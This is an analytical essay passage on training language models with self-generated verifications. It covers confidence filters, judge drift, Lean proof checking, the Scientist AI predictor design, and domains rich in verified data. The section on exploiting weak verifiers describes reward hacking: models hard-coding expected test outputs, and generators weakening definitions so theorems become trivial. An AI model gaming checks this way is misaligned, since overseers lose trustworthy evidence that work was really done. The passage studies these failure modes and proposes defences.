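Self-checking can still be useful because the inequality doesn't account for the effort of calculation. A model may fail to find the factors of 8,633 but, once it has guessed 89 and 97, confirm them by multiplying. The answer already followed from the rules of arithmetic, so an ideal posterior would not change. But a real network only approximates that posterior, and training on confirmed calculations can bring it closer. Multiplying the numbers is a much better check than the model's reported confidence because anyone can repeat the calculation.

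*Mind the Gap* (2024) defines the "generation-verification gap" to measure how much a verifier can improve on a generator's answers by giving the better ones more weight. For a generator that is already right 99 per cent of the time, the gain can be at most one percentage point, and the remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle. According to *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the quality of the starting model also limits what a single round can achieve.

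The evidence for using a model's confidence as a verifier is mixed. In Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue task, the generator listed 50 candidate answers for each matrix. At least one candidate was within 1 per cent of the truth for 60.4 per cent of matrices, but the candidate the model assigned the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2 per cent, slightly worse than the 20.2 per cent it achieved without a list. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found that training a model to give better answers did not make it correspondingly better at checking them.

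Confidence is an especially poor filter for uncertain events. If a model gives rain a 70 per cent chance and keeps only its more probable answer, every retained forecast is "rain", and the next model learns a probability of 100 per cent. This is an extreme case of sampling at reduced temperature.

A self-trained verifier can also drift. Li, Sun and Deng describe a judge model that had to infer what each user wanted and decide whether a response complied. They repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts while leaving the responses unchanged. It accepted fewer responses each round, until it rejected nearly all of them. Its individual criticisms looked reasonable throughout, so reading a sample of them would not have revealed the problem.

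### Exploiting a weak verifier

Training a generator on accepted items favours whatever gets accepted. Li, Sun and Deng argue that learning tends to settle on the simplest pattern that earns acceptance. This speeds up learning if that pattern is correctness, but otherwise it leads to reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the check without doing the task. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, describe a typical symptom in systems that alternate between checking and revising an answer: the verifier's scores keep rising while accuracy stays the same.

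Training on verified outputs can make a rare exploit common, even if the model has no intention of cheating. For example, a program can pass a test suite by storing the expected outputs instead of calculating them. Suppose a model writes one such program for every 20 correct ones. The tests pass all the stored-output programs but fail a fifth of the correct ones for running too slowly. Training on the accepted programs then multiplies the ratio of stored-output programs to correct ones by 1.25 in each round. Stored-output programs grow from 5 per cent of the two kinds combined to 32 per cent after ten rounds and 81 per cent after twenty, while the pass rate rises in every round.

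Proof checkers are much harder to fool, but a generator can still weaken a definition until the theorem becomes trivial. Xena therefore recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody had yet systematically tested the code in OpenAI's October release. Developers can make these checks harder to exploit by hiding some of the tests, replacing tests often, and having someone other than the generator write the formal statement.

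The Scientist AI design would limit the damage by training its predictor on the record "this program passed these 40 tests", which is true even if the program only stores the expected outputs. Training would not reward the predictor for getting a program accepted, and if other records show the same program failing on new inputs, the predictor can learn that passing those tests is weak evidence of correctness.

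The timing of the check also matters. A proof checker or test suite that runs in the laboratory before release fits Bengio and colleagues' rule because it doesn't depend on the effects of deployment. Approval from a released model's users doesn't fit, because it depends on those effects. A developer who trains on answers that users accepted recreates the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, which converges on the outputs people like most.

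### Where verified data is plentiful

Mathematics has the largest supply of sound verdicts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the October release, in which roughly 325 papers came with Lean code. Other mathematicians can add to this supply by following the instructions in Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), which anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* also found consistently larger gains from verification on mathematical and logical tasks than on other tasks.

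In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), some of the people who built this field, support a large coordinated effort but warn that formalising everything as fast as possible would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. The number of records, n, is also a poor measure of how useful data is for training. A million minor variations on one lemma would increase n but add almost nothing that a predictor couldn't work out for itself.

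A theorem doesn't go out of date, so new proofs don't update a predictor's knowledge of the world. Code is more useful for this, because developers can run generated programs against the newest version of a library and record what happens. Such records could replace some of what a frozen snapshot loses, especially for fast-changing libraries such as PyTorch. A predictor could learn from these real outputs how the current version behaves, even if a model had written every test program.

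Experiments can supply new facts about nature, but each takes equipment, materials and time. A model can propose a thousand chemical reactions in a minute, but a laboratory might test only a few dozen in a week. The model's choice of questions therefore influences the resulting data more than it does in mathematics, where a computer can check nearly everything the model proposes.

Forecasts can be checked reliably against what happens, but a developer has to wait a year to check a one-year forecast. Many outcomes also depend on the same few causes, so a thousand resolved questions may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones would. Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome, which developers can avoid by keeping practice forecasts sealed until the events have happened. A faster method is to train a model on data up to 2022 and test it on questions that have since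 been settled, but the supply of past events is fixed and each one can serve as a fresh test only once.

For history and social questions, often no procedure can return "true" or "false". A verifier can compare a statement about the causes of the 1848 revolutions with letters and newspapers, but these are also claims by people with limited knowledge and their own motives. Bengio and colleagues accept that most real-world data outside formal science consists of such claims. They would have the predictor treat the underlying facts as unknowns and estimate their probabilities from all the attributed records together. A model could still help by suggesting which unread archive to scan next. Letters scanned there would provide new evidence, which generated text about 1848 cannot do.
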